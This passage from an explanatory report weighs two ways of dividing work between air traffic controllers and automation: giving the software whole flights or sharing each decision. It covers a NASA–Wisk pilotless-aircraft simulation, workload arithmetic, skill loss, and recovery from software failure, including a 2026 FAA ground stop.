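The timing can still be tight. Suppose an ambulance helicopter needs to cross a circular zone 5 kilometres wide. A drone at the centre flying at 15 metres per second needs 167 seconds to get out. A helicopter flying at 60 metres per second covers 10 kilometres in that time, so the controller has to close the zone while the helicopter is at least that far from its edge. The controller can decide this without knowing each drone's route, but a display should show how long the zone will take to clear and flag any drone that is not leaving, because neither is obvious from a map full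 of moving dots.

Having one controller supervise 200 automated drones is an extreme case of assigning whole flights to the machine. The controller has almost no awareness of individual drones and cannot take over all 200 if the software fails. Safety then depends on each drone having its own fallback, such as landing at a known site.

### One supervisor and three aircraft

A passenger aircraft without a pilot on board adds another person to the system. In July 2026, NASA and Wisk, a company developing a pilotless air taxi, ran a simulation in which one supervisor oversaw three autonomous aircraft. The supervisor of the aircraft and the air traffic controller have different jobs, which under the usual division of responsibility in aviation would look like this:

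| Event | Aircraft supervisor | Air traffic controller |
|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft are about to pass too close | Makes sure the aircraft follows the instruction, or reports that it can't | Decides which aircraft moves, and gives the instruction |
| A battery drains too fast | Chooses where to land and asks for a route | Clears other traffic from the route |
| The link to one aircraft fails | Tries to restore it and tells the controller what the aircraft will do by itself | Keeps other traffic away from that path |

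The number three describes only the supervisor's job. The controller still has three aircraft to keep apart, along with everyone else's, and now reaches all of them through one person. Suppose each aircraft needs the supervisor's attention a sixth of the time, independently of the others. When the controller calls one of them, the chance that at least one of the other two also needs the supervisor is

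1 − (5/6)² = 31%

In the earlier queueing example with three vehicles, the average wait was 30 seconds. An air taxi flying at 120 knots covers a nautical mile in that time. A controller used to pilots answering within a few seconds would have to give instructions earlier or leave wider gaps between aircraft, which could use up some of the airspace the new aircraft need. Letting the aircraft accept simple instructions directly would shorten the wait, but the supervisor might then miss a change of course.

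A supervisor who copes comfortably with three aircraft could still be slowing down the controller, so a test of this arrangement should measure the effects on both. Researchers should record the supervisor's workload and how well the supervisor can explain what each aircraft is doing. They should also record how long the controller waits between giving an instruction and seeing the aircraft respond, especially for the slowest few responses.

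A single failure can also disrupt both jobs. If the supervisor's workstation loses power, the controller has three unresponsive aircraft at once. Mallard's check for lost radio contact, which assumes every aircraft flies on for 15 minutes without instructions, would be a useful model for planning the routes of such aircraft.

### Whole flights or shared decisions?

Either arrangement can work in quiet traffic. It is harder to ensure that controllers understand the traffic, keep their skills and can recover when the software stops. The arithmetic here and experiments from other settings suggest what to expect, but they can't replace trials with working controllers.

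If the controller and the machine each handle whole flights, the controller will have good situation awareness of their own flights, because people learn about a plan by working it out, as in Marquez and Cummings's lunar experiment. Their awareness of the machine's flights will be much weaker. Sharing every decision with the machine spreads the controller's attention more evenly, but may make it shallow everywhere, as with the airline pilots who looked at a finished route on a national map and found it fine.

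Shallow knowledge of every flight seems worse than patchy knowledge when the software makes a subtle mistake on a flight the controller has just approved. But if the controller suddenly has to take over a flight the software was handling, patchy knowledge is worse. A system like the Reduced Autonomy Workspace, which saves its less urgent questions for a quiet moment, could help with the second problem by drawing the controller's attention to such a flight before it becomes difficult.

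**Skill loss.** If automation handles the simple flights, controllers keep practising the difficult ones. Experienced staff may like this, but trainees need simple traffic to learn on, and a shift of only hard problems is tiring. If controllers instead approve suggestions for every flight, they see all kinds of traffic but practise judging solutions more than finding them. A supervisor could ask them to solve some conflicts before the software shows its answer. The remedy is easier to arrange when automation handles whole flights, because the controller can take back a mixed set of them for part of each shift. Neither arrangement gives much practice at steering aircraft around storms without lanes, so controllers would need simulator training for that.

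**Recovery from failure.** Suppose the software stops while it is handling ten flights, and the controller needs 20 seconds to understand each one. Reviewing all ten takes 200 seconds, during which each aircraft flies about 27 miles. This delay is dangerous if any two of them needed an instruction in the first minute. If the software had accepted only plans that stay safe for 15 minutes without further instructions, the controller would have time to review every flight. Mallard's radio test was meant for pilots who can't hear the controller, but it also protects against software failure, because in both cases aircraft receive no new instructions.

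When decisions are shared, the controller already gives every instruction, so there are no aircraft to take over if the automation fails. The danger is having too much traffic to handle without its suggestions. If managers raise a sector's limit from 20 aircraft to 26 because suggestions make the work easier, a failure can leave the controller with six more aircraft than the old limit allowed. Managers should count the extra capacity only if they can move the extra flights elsewhere before the next conflicts are due.

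For routine cruising flights, assigning the whole flight to automation seems better, provided the automation always keeps a 15-minute buffer and moves its own aircraft in mixed conflicts. In dense or stormy airspace, where flights can't be kept in separate groups, the controller needs to stay involved in every decision.

A real failure shows how much recovery depends on equipment that the planner and the controller share. On 13 November 2026, the FAA halted departures across the country for more than four hours because radar data and radio communication were unreliable. Ryan's *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports that over 3,500 aircraft were in the air at the time. Officials blamed overloaded switches and routers, but CBS News's *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) cites sources who said a network update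 had caused the failure. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the SMART AI system could not have contributed, because it has no connection to the systems that controllers use to track and direct aircraft.

That separation protects controllers from a fault in SMART. A planner like Mallard could not be separated in the same way, because it needs live aircraft positions and a way to pass on instructions. In an outage like November's, it would lose its data, just as controllers lost some of theirs, so its last plan would have to remain safe without live positions or further instructions.
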